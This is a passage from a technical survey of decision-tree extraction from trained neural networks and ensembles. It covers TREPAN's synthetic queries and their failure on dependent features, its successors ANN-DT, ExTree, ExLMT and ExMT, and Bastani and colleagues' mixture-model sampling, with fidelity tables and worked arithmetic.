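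NETtalk is a harder case for the explanation. Its features also depend on each other, because once a word has ended, every later position in the window must be a dash. Judging from the number of words and letters, the position right after the middle letter is a dash in about 18% of windows, the next one in 37% and the last one in 55%. The figures for the positions before the middle letter are the same in reverse. If TREPAN draws these six positions independently, about 28% of its windows at the root will have a letter beyond a dash on the right and about 28% will have one on the left, so about half will be impossible. The queries still raised fidelity. Impossible inputs do harm only if the network's answers to them change the tree's tests or labels, and perhaps the networks treated a window with a stray letter much as they would have treated it without one.

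### How far the input model can mislead

One can bound the harm with the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If P is the distribution of real inputs and Q is the input model, the distance is

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

For discrete features, it also equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all inputs x. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no input can come from both.

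Take any tree and any network, and let A be the set of inputs on which they agree. The tree's fidelity on real inputs is P(A), and its fidelity on inputs from the model is Q(A). The difference between them cannot exceed the largest such difference over all sets, so

|fidelity under P − fidelity under Q| ≤ TV(P, Q)

If the distance is 0.02 and the tree agrees with the network on 95% of inputs from the model, it agrees on between 93% and 97% of real inputs. The argument holds for any tree and any network, however the extractor found the tree.

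A similar bound applies to the choice of tree. Let δ be the distance, T the most faithful tree of a given size on inputs from the model, and T* the most faithful tree of that size on real inputs. Then

fidelity of T under P ≥ fidelity of T under Q − δ ≥ fidelity of T* under Q − δ ≥ fidelity of T* under P − 2δ

The middle step holds because T is the best tree under Q. An extractor that found the best tree for the input model would lose at most 2δ by using that model instead of the real distribution. TREPAN has no such guarantee because its greedy search may miss the best tree under either distribution.

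For a single pair of equal features, P gives probability 1/2 to each of the two possible combinations, and Q gives 1/4 to each of the four. The four differences are all 1/4, so the distance, which is half their sum, is 1/2. For k pairs, the distance is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, because real inputs always respect the equalities and inputs from the model do so with probability 2⁻ᵏ. With five pairs it is 0.969. This distance alone guarantees only that a tree with 99% fidelity on the model's inputs will agree with the network on about 2% of real ones.

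No better bound is possible without further assumptions. In the worst case, a tree would disagree with the network on exactly the inputs that respect all five equalities, giving it a fidelity of 96.9% under the model and 0% on real data. In NETtalk, the distance at the root must be at least about 0.48, because impossible windows make up that share of the model's inputs and none of the real ones. The bound therefore allowed a severe loss of fidelity there, but no such loss occurred.

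Training examples reduce the distance. If a share λ of the inputs at a node come from the model (Q) and the rest from the real distribution (P), a set A has probability (1 − λ)P(A) + λQ(A) in the mixture. This differs from P(A) by λ|P(A) − Q(A)|, so the distance from P is λ times what it would be with inputs from the model alone. In the invented example with five pairs, it falls from 0.969 to 0.758 × 0.969 = 0.735 at the root. λ rises towards 1 lower in the tree because fewer training examples reach each node.

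Leaving out the queries removes this error but exposes the tree to chance variation in a small sample. If every split were even, a node at depth five would have about 9 training examples in the heart-disease task, 13 for promoters, 76 for telephone faults and 153 for NETtalk. With 9 patients, almost any plausible synthetic data may improve the choice of test. With 76 telephone faults, the real examples can support a reasonable choice, so misleading queries can do more harm. NETtalk again fits this explanation less well, though it needs more examples per node because its seven features have up to 27 values each and its trees must separate five classes.

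As a remedy, Craven proposed an input model that represents the known dependencies between features, such as a Bayesian network. TREPAN would then need an additional algorithm to draw inputs that satisfy the tests on the path to a node. Later extractors, including that of Bastani and colleagues, use input models that capture dependencies.

A simpler safeguard would be to grow one tree with queries and one without, and keep whichever agrees better with the network on the validation set. In the telephone task, a tenth of the training examples is about 240 cases. With that many, the standard error of a fidelity of 89.3% is 2 percentage points, so a gap of nearly six points would probably be detectable. With the 27 validation patients in the heart-disease task, the standard error is close to 4 points even at a fidelity of 96%, so chance could easily determine which tree is kept.

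## ANN-DT and other successors, 1999 to 2015

Craven's remedy for impossible queries was an input model that represents the dependencies between features. In *ANN-DT*, Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws (1999) did without an input model and built queries directly from training examples. They worked in chemical engineering at Stellenbosch University and wanted a method that also handled networks with continuous outputs.

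### Queries between training examples

ANN-DT starts with a trained network and its training data. It generates new inputs by interpolating between training examples, gets the network's output for each, and grows a binary tree from the results, much as CART does.

To keep the queries realistic, ANN-DT places them near existing examples. Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, describes two measures of nearness that it can use. One is ordinary Euclidean distance. The other, which the statistician John Gower proposed in 1971, suits data that mix numerical and discrete features. For k features it is

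d(x, y) = (1/k) Σᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is |xᵢ − yᵢ| divided by the range of the feature if it is numerical. If it is discrete, dᵢ is 0 when the two values are the same and 1 when they differ.

A limit on this distance does not rule out every impossible input. In the invented clinic with 13 features, a pregnant man differs from some real male patient in a single discrete feature, so his distance from the data can be as small as 1/13, or about 0.077. A limit below 1/13 would exclude him, but it would also exclude every other input that differs from its nearest example in any discrete feature.

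### Interpolation and independent draws on the same data

Suppose an engineer connects six resistors in turn to a 12-volt battery and records the resistance and the current. Their product is always 12:

| Resistance (ohms) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (amperes) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

TREPAN's input model draws the two features separately. Even without the noise that its kernel density estimate adds, it can produce 36 combinations, and only six of them are possible with this battery. Interpolation halfway between two neighbouring examples also gives the wrong voltage, but the errors are much smaller:

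| Query | How it arises | Implied voltage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ohm, 1 ampere | Independent draws | 1 |
| 12 ohms, 12 amperes | Independent draws | 144 |
| 1.5 ohms, 9 amperes | Between the first two examples | 13.5 |
| 3.5 ohms, 3.5 amperes | Between the third and fourth | 12.25 |
| 6.5 ohms, 6.5 amperes | Between the first and last | 42.25 |

The last row shows why the examples have to be close together. A straight line between two distant points on a curve can pass far from the curve, and a line between two separate clusters passes through the empty space between them.

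Interpolation exactly preserves any linear relationship that holds in both examples. If one voltage is the difference between two others in both examples, it is also the difference in any example interpolated between them. Interpolation would therefore have avoided impossible voltages of this kind in Craven's telephone task.

Discrete features are harder to interpolate, because nothing lies halfway between "male" and "female". An extractor could copy each discrete value from one of the two examples at random, but between a man and a pregnant woman it would then produce a pregnant man a quarter of the time. TREPAN's model produced a pregnant man in 2.2% of all draws in the same clinic, and interpolation could do worse if it paired men with pregnant women often enough.

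Interpolation also produces less varied inputs than drawing each feature independently. Eight patients form 28 pairs, so the queries between them lie on 28 line segments. If no two patients share a value for any of 13 features, independent draws can combine their values in 8¹³ ways, or about 5.5 × 10¹¹. Many of these combinations may be impossible, but some describe realistic patients that interpolating between two examples could not produce.

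### Continuous outputs and the choice of feature

TREPAN queries the network only for a class, so it treats a heart patient with an output of 0.51 the same as one with an output of 0.99. ANN-DT can use the output itself, so it can also imitate networks that predict a quantity, such as the yield of a chemical process.

Its standard criterion comes from CART. For a test that divides a set S into subsets S₁, …, Sₙ, the learner calculates the weighted variance of the network's outputs,

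V = Σᵢ (|Sᵢ| / |S|) · Var(Sᵢ)

and chooses the test with the smallest V. If the network's outputs for four inputs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, their variance is 0.125. A test that separates the two low outputs from the two high ones reduces V to 0.0025. Each leaf then predicts the mean of the outputs that reach it, here 0.15 and 0.85.

Like information gain, this criterion can overlook a feature that matters only in combination with another. Suppose a, b and c are independent yes-or-no features, each "yes" half the time. The network's output is 1 if exactly one of a and b is "yes" and 0 otherwise, plus 0.1 if c is "yes". The variance of the output is 0.2525. Testing a or b leaves it unchanged, while testing c lowers it to 0.25. The learner would therefore test c first, although changing c moves the output by only 0.1 and changing a or b alone always moves it by 1.

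The first version of Schmitz and colleagues' algorithm, ANN-DT(e), uses weighted variance to choose both the feature and the threshold for each split. The second, ANN-DT(s), chooses the feature by analyzing how significantly each one affects the network's output, and uses weighted variance only for the threshold. In the example, a measure based on how far the output moves would select a or b. Testing a and then b in each branch reduces the variance to 0.0025 with three tests, whereas a tree that starts with c would need seven to do as well.

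### ANN-DT against CART

In their abstract, Schmitz and colleagues report that ANN-DT compared favourably with CART in three case studies, and that the significance analysis had clear benefits in certain cases. Dancey gives figures for an artificial task from their study, in which the value to predict is

y = sin(4πθ − φ) + 0.3x + 0.2e

Here θ and x lie between 0 and 1, φ takes one of two values, and e is standard normal noise. A fourth feature, s, has no effect. The training set has 300 random points, and the test set has 1,200 points without noise. The first column of results gives R² against the true values. The second gives fidelity to the network, presumably measured as R² against the network's outputs, since the share of identical answers is not a usable measure for continuous outputs.

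| Model | R² | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 86.1% | |
| CART | 32.9% | 27.5% |
| ANN-DT(e), weighted variance | 77.6% | 84.0% |
| ANN-DT(s), significance analysis | 82.3% | 87.2% |

The gap between CART and ANN-DT(e) reflects at least two changes, because ANN-DT learns from the network's outputs and from additional inputs. But noise accounts for only about 7% of the variance in the training values, so cleaner values alone seem unlikely to explain a rise in R² from 32.9% to 77.6%. The additional inputs probably contributed a good deal. The two versions of ANN-DT differ less from each other, and comparing them suggests that the significance analysis raised fidelity by about three points on this task.

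Neither comparison tests the main attraction of interpolation. The features in this task are independent, so TREPAN's sampling method would have produced examples as realistic as those from interpolation.

### Searching for useful inputs

Also in 1999, R. Krishnan, G. Sivakumar and P. Bhattacharya proposed querying the trained network with a genetic algorithm to find prototypes, or representative inputs. A genetic algorithm repeatedly keeps the best candidates in a population and combines and alters them. The method then selects a subset of the prototypes, and a standard learner such as ID3 builds a tree from it.

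Such a search does not need an estimate of how often each kind of input occurs, but its results then don't reflect those frequencies. A class that covers 1% of real cases could supply half the prototypes. Combining parts of two candidates can also separate values that always occur together in real data. The resulting tree and one learned from the original data would be trained on different inputs and different labels, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of the synthetic inputs.

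*Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* presents a more targeted method that generates artificial points around training examples on which the model has low confidence. A patient with an output of 0.52 is more useful for locating the network's boundary than one with an output of 0.99. But points chosen this way overrepresent difficult cases, so an extractor that uses them to label a mixed leaf or estimate its reach may get the wrong result. Dancey mentions another danger, which arose when Eric Baum used active learning for character recognition and the learner created images with no recognisable characters.

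### ExTree keeps TREPAN's sampling

In *Decision tree extraction from trained neural networks*, Dancey, McLean and Bandar (2004) went back to sampling each feature separately. Their algorithm, ExTree, relabels the training examples with the network's outputs and generates new inputs at each node, as TREPAN does. Like C4.5, it uses single-feature tests, ranks them by gain ratio, and creates one branch for every value of a discrete feature.

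Two of the changes affect the queries. ExTree has no m-of-n tests, so the bias in TREPAN's DrawInstance routine cannot arise. ExTree also refits its input model at every node, without first applying TREPAN's statistical test. In the invented clinic, it would generate no records of pregnant men below a test for sex, but its model would be fitted to fewer patients at each level.

ExTree grows a full tree and then prunes it, replacing a subtree with a leaf if this lowers the error on a validation set. It can add synthetic inputs to this set. Adding them makes the error estimate less variable but weakens a safeguard in TREPAN, which chooses its final tree using only real examples.

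Dancey shows the value of the queries on the Monk's problems, three artificial tasks that involve classifying 432 possible robots by six discrete features. In the first task, a robot belongs to the target class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. C4.5 learned from 124 robots and classified 76% of all 432 correctly. It tested jacket colour first, which left only 95 training robots for the other three colours, and then chose irrelevant features such as whether the robot wears a tie. With 500 synthetic robots at each node, ExTree's tree classified all 432 correctly.

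The network also classified every robot correctly, so relabelling changed nothing, and each tree's fidelity equals its accuracy. The main difference between the two trees is therefore the synthetic robots. The setting is very favourable to synthetic queries, though. The features are independent across the 432 robots, and only 108 robots have a jacket of any given colour, so 500 random draws from those 108 would include about 99% of them. In the third task, 5% of the training labels were wrong. ExTree again classified every robot correctly, against 97% for C4.5, but the network had corrected the labels, and that alone could explain the improvement.

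### The effect of the queries on twelve data sets

Dancey also tested ExTree on 12 benchmark data sets, using ten-fold cross-validation repeated ten times. For each data set, he extracted trees from the relabelled training examples alone, then from those examples plus one, two or four times as many synthetic inputs. This nearly repeats Craven's lesion experiment, but Dancey gives the exact figures, which Craven did not.

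The table shows fidelity on held-out data from the same source. C4.5 learned from the true labels. The last column shows ExLMT, a later version of ExTree.

| Data set | Examples | C4.5 | Relabelled only | ExTree, 1× synthetic | ExTree, 4× synthetic | ExLMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance scale | 625 | 77.5% | 77.4% | 80.8% | 88.1% | 93.9% |
| Sonar | 208 | 73.4% | 77.9% | 77.3% | 76.5% | 84.5% |
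| Diabetes | 768 | 83.9% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Heart disease | 270 | 85.8% | 90.9% | 92.3% | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Hepatitis | 155 | 87.0% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 96.3% |
| Housing | 506 | 85.2% | 90.0% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 93.0% |
| Labor contracts | 57 | 81.2% | 84.4% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| Wine | 178 | 90.6% | 91.4% | 93.0% | 92.6% | 96.2% |
| Grub damage | 155 | 53.1% | 77.7% | 79.3% | 80.6% | 88.2% |
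| Zoo animals | 101 | 94.8% | 96.1% | 96.0% | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| Iris flowers | 150 | 97.1% | 96.9% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 95.8% |
| Primary tumour | 339 | 55.9% | 68.1% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 84.2% |
| Average | | 80.5% | 86.3% | 87.6% | 88.6% | 93.3% |

Most of ExTree's advantage over C4.5 comes from relabelling the training examples with the network's predictions, which raised average fidelity by 5.8 percentage points without any synthetic inputs. Adding as many synthetic inputs as training examples gained another 1.4 points, and adding four times as many gained 2.3.

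Dancey compared ExTree with C4.5 using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences across data sets by size. When applied to the differences between ExTree and the relabelled trees, the same test gives p = 0.027 for an equal number of synthetic inputs, 0.23 for twice as many and 0.027 for four times as many. These results suggest a modest benefit that varied considerably between data sets.

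Two data sets, balance scale and labor contracts, account for about two thirds of the total gain with four times as many synthetic inputs. The balance-scale data contain every combination of four features with five values each (5⁴ = 625 examples), so the features are exactly independent, as TREPAN and ExTree assume. The labor data have only 57 examples, so even imperfect synthetic inputs could plausibly help.

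Fidelity fell slightly on the sonar and zoo data, by at most 2.4 points, at every number of synthetic inputs. The sonar features measure the energy in 60 frequency bands, and neighbouring bands are likely to be correlated. Drawing each zoo feature independently can produce a feathered animal that gives milk. Dancey suggests that when features depend strongly on each other, a tree can become more faithful over the whole feature space but less faithful where the real data lie. Craven gave the same explanation for his telephone result, where the loss was much larger. Dancey did not test the explanation by changing the input model.

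Trees grown from the relabelled data plus an equal number of synthetic inputs averaged 61 nodes, compared with 32 for the relabelled data alone, and they were larger on 11 of the 12 data sets. Some of the gain in fidelity may come from this extra size, and a reader who can manage only 30 nodes might see no gain.

However, ExTree used few queries by TREPAN's standards. Four times the size of the heart dataset is about a thousand inputs, whereas the version of TREPAN in Craven's thesis used 10,000 at every node. On the balance-scale data, fidelity was still rising steeply at the largest number of queries Dancey tried, so the experiment may understate how much queries can improve fidelity when the input model is right.

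### ExLMT puts a model in each leaf

The ExLMT algorithm in *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks* (Dancey, Bandar and McLean, 2007) kept the sampling method but put a logistic regression in each leaf instead of a single class. The regression computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into class probabilities, so the tree can represent a diagonal boundary without approximating it through a series of single-feature tests.

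One leaf from their tree for the diabetes data has the score

15.49 − 0.13·pregnancies − 0.08·glucose + 0.04·blood pressure − 0.02·skin thickness − 0.13·body mass − 2.49·pedigree

where a positive score favours "no diabetes" and pedigree measures family history. Take a woman with two pregnancies, a glucose level of 150, a blood pressure of 70, a skin thickness of 30, a body mass index of 30 and a pedigree of 0.5. Her score is 0.285. If her glucose were 160, it would be −0.515, and the leaf would predict diabetes.

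As the 2007 paper describes it, ExLMT works as follows:

1. Relabel the training examples with the network's answers.
2. Draw synthetic inputs, one feature at a time, and have the network label them.
3. Fit a logistic model to all of these inputs.
4. Choose the test with the highest gain ratio and divide the inputs between the branches.
5. In each branch, copy the parent's logistic model and refine it with the inputs that reached the branch.
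6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 in each branch, as long as it has at least ten inputs and more than one class.

All the queries come before the first test, so the lower nodes run short of inputs. Step 5 partly compensates, because a model at a lower node starts with weights that its ancestors fitted to many more inputs and only adjusts them.

ExLMT's average fidelity was 93.3%, compared with 87.6% for ExTree with the same number of synthetic inputs, and it was higher on ten of the 12 data sets. The exceptions were zoo and iris. ExLMT's fidelity figures for those two may be wrong, because they are identical to the accuracies Dancey gives for it on the same data, 93.7% and 95.8%, which suggests that he copied them from the wrong table. His thesis also lists the fidelity of the relabelled trees as that of C4.5 when it introduces ExLMT's results, so it understates ExLMT's improvement over ordinary C4.5.

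Both extractors used synthetic inputs, so this comparison mainly measures the effect of replacing ordinary leaves with logistic models. Dancey and colleagues did not run ExLMT without queries. Logistic models may need queries less than ordinary leaves do, because a weighted sum can extend a pattern into regions with few examples.

The improvement also came with some loss of readability. ExLMT's trees had 11 nodes on average, compared with ExTree's 61, but many were just a single logistic model. On the zoo data, the trees averaged 1.68 nodes. Since a tree with even one test has at least three nodes, at least about two thirds of them must have had no tests. Dancey and colleagues considered the diabetes leaf at least as easy to understand as the 23-node subtree that C4.5 grew in its place, but they acknowledged that such judgements are subjective.

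### TREPAN's sampling with a continuous oracle

Dancey's ExMT samples each feature separately, as TREPAN does, but it labels the samples with the network's continuous outputs instead of classes and fits a linear regression in each leaf. Trees with linear leaves can be much smaller than trees with constant leaves, such as ANN-DT's. For example, one linear leaf reproduces the line y = x between 0 and 1 exactly, while a tree with four constant leaves of equal width has a root-mean-square error of 0.072.

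When leaves are linear, a splitting criterion based on variance can miss the best split. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and then falls back to 0. Two linear leaves that meet at x = 0.5 fit this perfectly, but splitting there leaves the variance of the outputs in each half as large as it was overall. ExMT(b), a version of ExMT, instead fits a line on each side of every candidate threshold and picks the threshold with the smallest error, which takes much more computation.

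ExMT(b) reached a fidelity of 88% on the task from the ANN-DT study, just above the 87.2% of ANN-DT(s). M5, a standard learner of trees with linear leaves, reached 56% when trained on the original data. ExMT(b) differs from ANN-DT(s) in both sampling method and leaves, and from M5 in both training labels and inputs, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the queries.

Dancey also compared ExMT with M5 on five data sets, but some of the fidelity figures cannot be right. On the data set for a machine that counts bolts, he reports a root-mean-square difference of 16.79 between ExMT(b)'s predictions and the network's. The tree's error against the true values was 4.94 and the network's was 3.72, so on the same data their predictions can differ by at most the sum of those errors, 8.66.

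X-TREPAN, which Awudu Karim and Shangbo Zhou published in 2015, likewise extends TREPAN to regression problems. They compared its accuracy and comprehensibility with those of C4.5 and a version of TREPAN restricted to single-feature tests. The restricted version also uses synthetic inputs, and C4.5 differs from X-TREPAN in its labels and tests as well as its inputs, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the synthetic queries.

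## Mixture models and sampling inside each node, 2017

Craven's remedy for impossible queries required an input model that captures dependencies between features and a way to sample from it at any node. In 2017, Bastani and colleagues met both requirements by modeling the inputs as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which is simple enough for a program to sample directly from the region that any node covers. They compared their method with born-again trees, an older method that cannot sample this way.

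### Born-again trees and rejection sampling

Leo Breiman, who co-created CART, and Nong Shang proposed born-again trees in 1996, the year Craven and Shavlik published TREPAN. They wanted to replace an ensemble of trees with a single tree that was nearly as accurate. Their method generates new inputs, labels them with the ensemble, and grows a tree from the labeled data. To generate an input, it copies a random training example. Each feature's value then has a fixed probability of being replaced by the value from another random example.

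The swapping probability determines how much of the dependence between features survives. Suppose two yes-or-no features are always equal in real data and are each "yes" half the time. They can differ in a synthetic input only if the method swaps at least one of them, and then they differ half the time. With a swapping probability of 0.25, they differ in (1 − 0.75²)/2, or about 22%, of synthetic inputs, compared with 50% for independent draws.

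The method draws inputs from the whole input space and keeps only those that reach a particular node, because it cannot sample from that node directly. This procedure is known as *rejection sampling*. If a fraction r of the draws reach the node, each usable input takes 1/r draws on average. A node reached by 1/32 of the draws therefore needs about 32,000 draws to get 1,000 inputs.

How many draws are wasted depends on the shape of the tree. If all 32 nodes at depth five had a reach of 1/32, the same 32,000 draws would supply about 1,000 inputs to each. But real trees are uneven. A node with a reach of 0.1% needs about a million draws to get 1,000 inputs, and nearly all of those draws land at nodes that already have enough. If the extractor instead draws 1,000 inputs once and passes them down the tree, a node with a reach of 1/32 gets about 31 of them and a node with a reach of 0.1% gets about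 one.

TREPAN does not have this problem with single-feature tests, because it restricts each feature to the values that the path allows before it draws samples. Bastani, Kim and Bastani do not cite TREPAN in either of their 2017 papers on their method. They present sampling inside the nodes as their advance over born-again trees, but only the mixture is new relative to TREPAN.

### Fitting the mixture and growing the tree

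The mixture has K components. Each has a weight φⱼ, and for every feature i it has a mean μⱼᵢ and a standard deviation σⱼᵢ. The density of an input x is

p(x) = Σⱼ φⱼ Πᵢ N(xᵢ; μⱼᵢ, σⱼᵢ²)

where N is the Gaussian density and the weights add up to 1. To draw an input, a program picks a component at random according to the weights, and then draws each feature separately from that component's Gaussians. The features are independent within a component, which is what "axis-aligned" means here, but they can depend on each other in the mixture as a whole.

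An algorithm called expectation maximisation fits the mixture to the training inputs. It starts with a rough guess and alternates between two steps. First, it calculates the probability that each component produced each training example. Then it re-estimates every component's weight, means and deviations, counting each example in proportion to those probabilities. For instance, if two equally weighted components have means of 0 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 1 counts 82% towards the first and 18% towards the second. The steps repeat until the fit stops improving, though the result may not be the best possible mixture.

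The extractor then grows the tree as follows:

1. Start with a single leaf that gives the most common class.
2. For each leaf, draw n inputs from the part of the mixture that reaches it, and have the model label them.
3. Find the leaf's best single-feature test.
4. Split the leaf whose best test has the highest gain, and label each new leaf with its most common class.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the tree reaches its size limit or no test has any gain.

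The gain of a test is H(node) − H(left branch) − H(right branch), where

H(C) = Pr[C] · (1 − Σ_y Pr[f(x) = y | C]²)

Here f is the model, and C stands for the conditions an input must meet to reach the node or branch, so Pr[C] is the reach. The term in brackets is the Gini impurity, which is 0 when all the inputs have the same class.

This gives a different order of expansion from TREPAN's. Of the two nodes compared earlier, one has a reach of 0.4 and a fidelity of 95%, and the other has a reach of 0.08 and a fidelity of 60%. TREPAN would expand the second one first because more disagreement remains there. But with two classes, their values of H are almost identical, at 0.0380 and 0.0384, so under this method the order depends on how much of H the best test at each node would remove. TREPAN cannot consider that because it picks the node before it searches for a test.

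TREPAN combines the training examples with the queries, but Bastani and colleagues use them only to fit the mixture, so every input that determines a test or a leaf's label is synthetic. Real examples therefore don't reduce the effect of errors in the mixture, even at the root.

### Drawing from a node's box

With only single-feature tests, the inputs that reach a node form a box. Each feature i must lie between a lower limit sᵢ and an upper limit tᵢ, either of which may be infinite. Some components have more of their probability inside the box than others, so the extractor first recalculates their weights:

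wⱼ = φⱼ Πᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It picks a component with probability proportional to wⱼ and draws each feature from that component's Gaussian, truncated to the range from sᵢ to tᵢ.

Suppose one feature, x, has two equally weighted components, N(0, 1) and N(3, 1), and the path to a node requires x > 2. The first component exceeds 2 with probability 0.023 and the second with probability 0.841. The weights are therefore

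- first component: 0.5 × 0.023 = 0.011, or about 3% of the total
- second component: 0.5 × 0.841 = 0.421, or about 97% of the total

The extractor takes 97% of its draws at this node from the second component. The total, 0.43, is the probability that an input drawn from the mixture reaches the node, so rejection sampling would need about 2.3 draws per usable input. If the path required x > 5 instead, rejection sampling would need about 88 draws, while the box method would still need one.

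These draws follow the mixture's distribution inside the box exactly. The bias in TREPAN's DrawInstance cannot arise, because it comes from m-of-n tests.

### Which dependencies a mixture captures

The example can be extended with a second feature, y, that averages 0 in the first component and 10 in the second, again with a standard deviation of 1. In the branch where x > 2, about 97% of the synthetic inputs will have y near 10, as they should. TREPAN could get a similar result with a local model, provided the difference passed its statistical test. At the root, though, a quarter of TREPAN's draws would combine an x from the first component with a y from the second, which the mixture would almost never do.

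A mixture can therefore represent dependencies that come from distinct groups in the data. In the invented clinic, one component for men and one for women would be enough to rule out pregnant men. (Discrete features require category probabilities instead of Gaussians, an extension Bastani and colleagues describe as easy.) But expectation maximisation fits the groups that best explain all the features together. It might separate young patients from old ones instead, and the samples would then include pregnant men again.

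Many separate dependencies are harder to represent. In the earlier example, k pairs of yes-or-no features are always equal within a pair. Since a component draws its features independently, it can guarantee that a pair is equal only by fixing both values. Each component therefore produces only one combination, and covering them all takes 2ᵏ components. Five pairs need 32 components and ten pairs need 1,024, more than the 404 patients in Bastani and colleagues' diabetes training set. Craven thought many dependencies of this general kind were why synthetic inputs lowered fidelity on his telephone data.

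Linear relationships between continuous features are also awkward. If y always equals x, and x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a mixture has to cover the diagonal with a row of small blobs. Treating these as K squares with sides of 1/K gives a rough average gap between x and y of 1/(3K), which is 0.33 for independent draws (K = 1) and 0.033 for ten components. A single tilted Gaussian could follow the line much more closely, but the probability that it falls in a box is not a simple product over the features, so the formula for the weights would no longer work. Bastani and colleagues left more expressive distributions for future work.

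TREPAN's kernel density estimate can follow a single feature's distribution closely, however irregular it is, while a mixture with few components smooths the distribution into a few bell curves. Both can produce negative values for features that are never negative.

### Fidelity against CART

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with CART trees on held-out data from the same source. For classification, they measured fidelity with the F₁ score, 2a/(2a + b), where a is the number of inputs that both the tree and the model assign to the target class, and b is the number that only one of them does. The score is 1 when the tree and the model agree perfectly. For tasks with numerical outputs, they used the mean squared difference between the tree's outputs and the model's, where lower is better.

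| Task | Model | Measure | Their trees | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Forest | F₁ | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Network | F₁ | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | Forest | F₁ | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | Network | F₁ | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Forest | F₁ | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Network | F₁ | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy | Forest | Squared difference | 2.29 | 2.51 |
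| Car fuel economy | Network | Squared difference | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | Forest | Squared difference | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Student grades | Network | Squared difference | 4.27 | 5.10 |
| Mountain car | Controller | Same action | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| Pendulum | Controller | Squared difference | 0.56 | 1.66 |

Their trees did better in all 12 rows. The rows are not independent, since five data sets appear twice, but even seven wins on seven data sets would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Most of the gains in F₁ are small, and the average is 0.027. The largest is for the prostate cancer forest, on a data set of only 97 patients, where a tree learner without queries has the least data to learn from.

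This comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of the queries than those between TREPAN and C4.5. In a short workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) explain that CART learned from the training inputs with the model's labels, and that they limited both kinds of tree to 31 nodes. The labels, type of test and size limit are therefore the same. The remaining differences are the synthetic inputs and the order in which the tree grows, and that order had little effect in Craven's experiments. But the comparison doesn't show whether the mixture matters, because an extractor that drew each feature independently might have beaten CART too.

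The workshop paper also tests cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The paper's tree chose the same action as the controller in 86.8% of held-out states, and the CART tree did so in 83.8%. But when each tree controlled the cart, the paper's tree earned an average reward of 190 out of a possible 200, while the CART tree earned 35.6. Two trees with similar fidelity can evidently disagree with the controller in very different states.

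### Fidelity against born-again trees

Bastani and colleagues generated the inputs for born-again trees from their own mixture model instead of using Breiman and Shang's method. Both methods therefore sampled from the same distribution and differed mainly in whether they could generate inputs for a specific node. They compared the methods on cart-pole and on a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features, such as diagnoses and prescriptions. Bastani and colleagues' trees had higher fidelity than both born-again and CART trees at every size they tried. They attribute this to the lower nodes, where rejection sampling yields few new inputs.

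The number of queries may account for part of the advantage. The diabetes experiment used n = 1,000, and their extractor draws n inputs at every leaf it considers splitting, so a tree with 31 nodes could require about 31,000 queries. If a born-again extractor drew 31,000 inputs at the root and the splits were even, it would still have over 1,900 at each node four levels down. With that many inputs, it might perform worse only in lopsided trees. The experiment supports having enough queries at every node, but it is weaker evidence that rejection sampling cannot provide them.

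The diabetes tree also shows why the lower nodes matter. In the subtree for patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it predicted low risk for those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least recently seen a doctor, who may have told them how to avoid diabetes. The correlation between abdominal pain and high risk was only 0.008 over all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. A tree can show such a pattern only after it has separated these patients from the rest, and by then a learner without queries has few examples left.

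To check that people could read the trees, Bastani and colleagues gave questions to 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered more accurately from a 31-node diabetes tree than from a rule list (p = 0.02). On a question about which part of the model applied to patients taking arthritis medication, 91% were right with the tree and 65% with the list. For four of the diabetes questions, Bastani and colleagues also worked out what the forest would answer. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four questions, and the rule list's answers matched on three. However, they calculated the forest's answers over inputs from the mixture, so any errors in the mixture would also affect this check.

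### How many queries make a tree stable

Two trees from the same network can have similar fidelity but different tests, because they learned from different random queries. This is a problem for anyone who reads the tests as an explanation of the network. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest with each method, compared every pair, and counted the share of nodes in the same position that had the same feature and threshold:

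| Queries (n) | Their method | Born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Since both methods used the same mixture, sampling inside the nodes is again the likely reason for the gap. But even with 20,000 queries, a third of the nodes differed between two runs of the better method.

Zhou and Hooker (2016), in *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation*, turned this around and asked how many queries a node needs before its test is stable. Suppose the best test beats the runner-up by a difference d in Gini impurity on n synthetic inputs. For large n, d is approximately normal with a variance of v/n, where v can be estimated from the sample. A second, independent sample would vary just as much, so the two differences would differ from each other with a variance of 2v/n. The probability that the second sample favours the runner-up is then about

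p = 1 − Φ(d / √(2v/n))

If p is above the chosen level α, the extractor draws more inputs, up to a total of

n′ = n · (z_α / z_p)²

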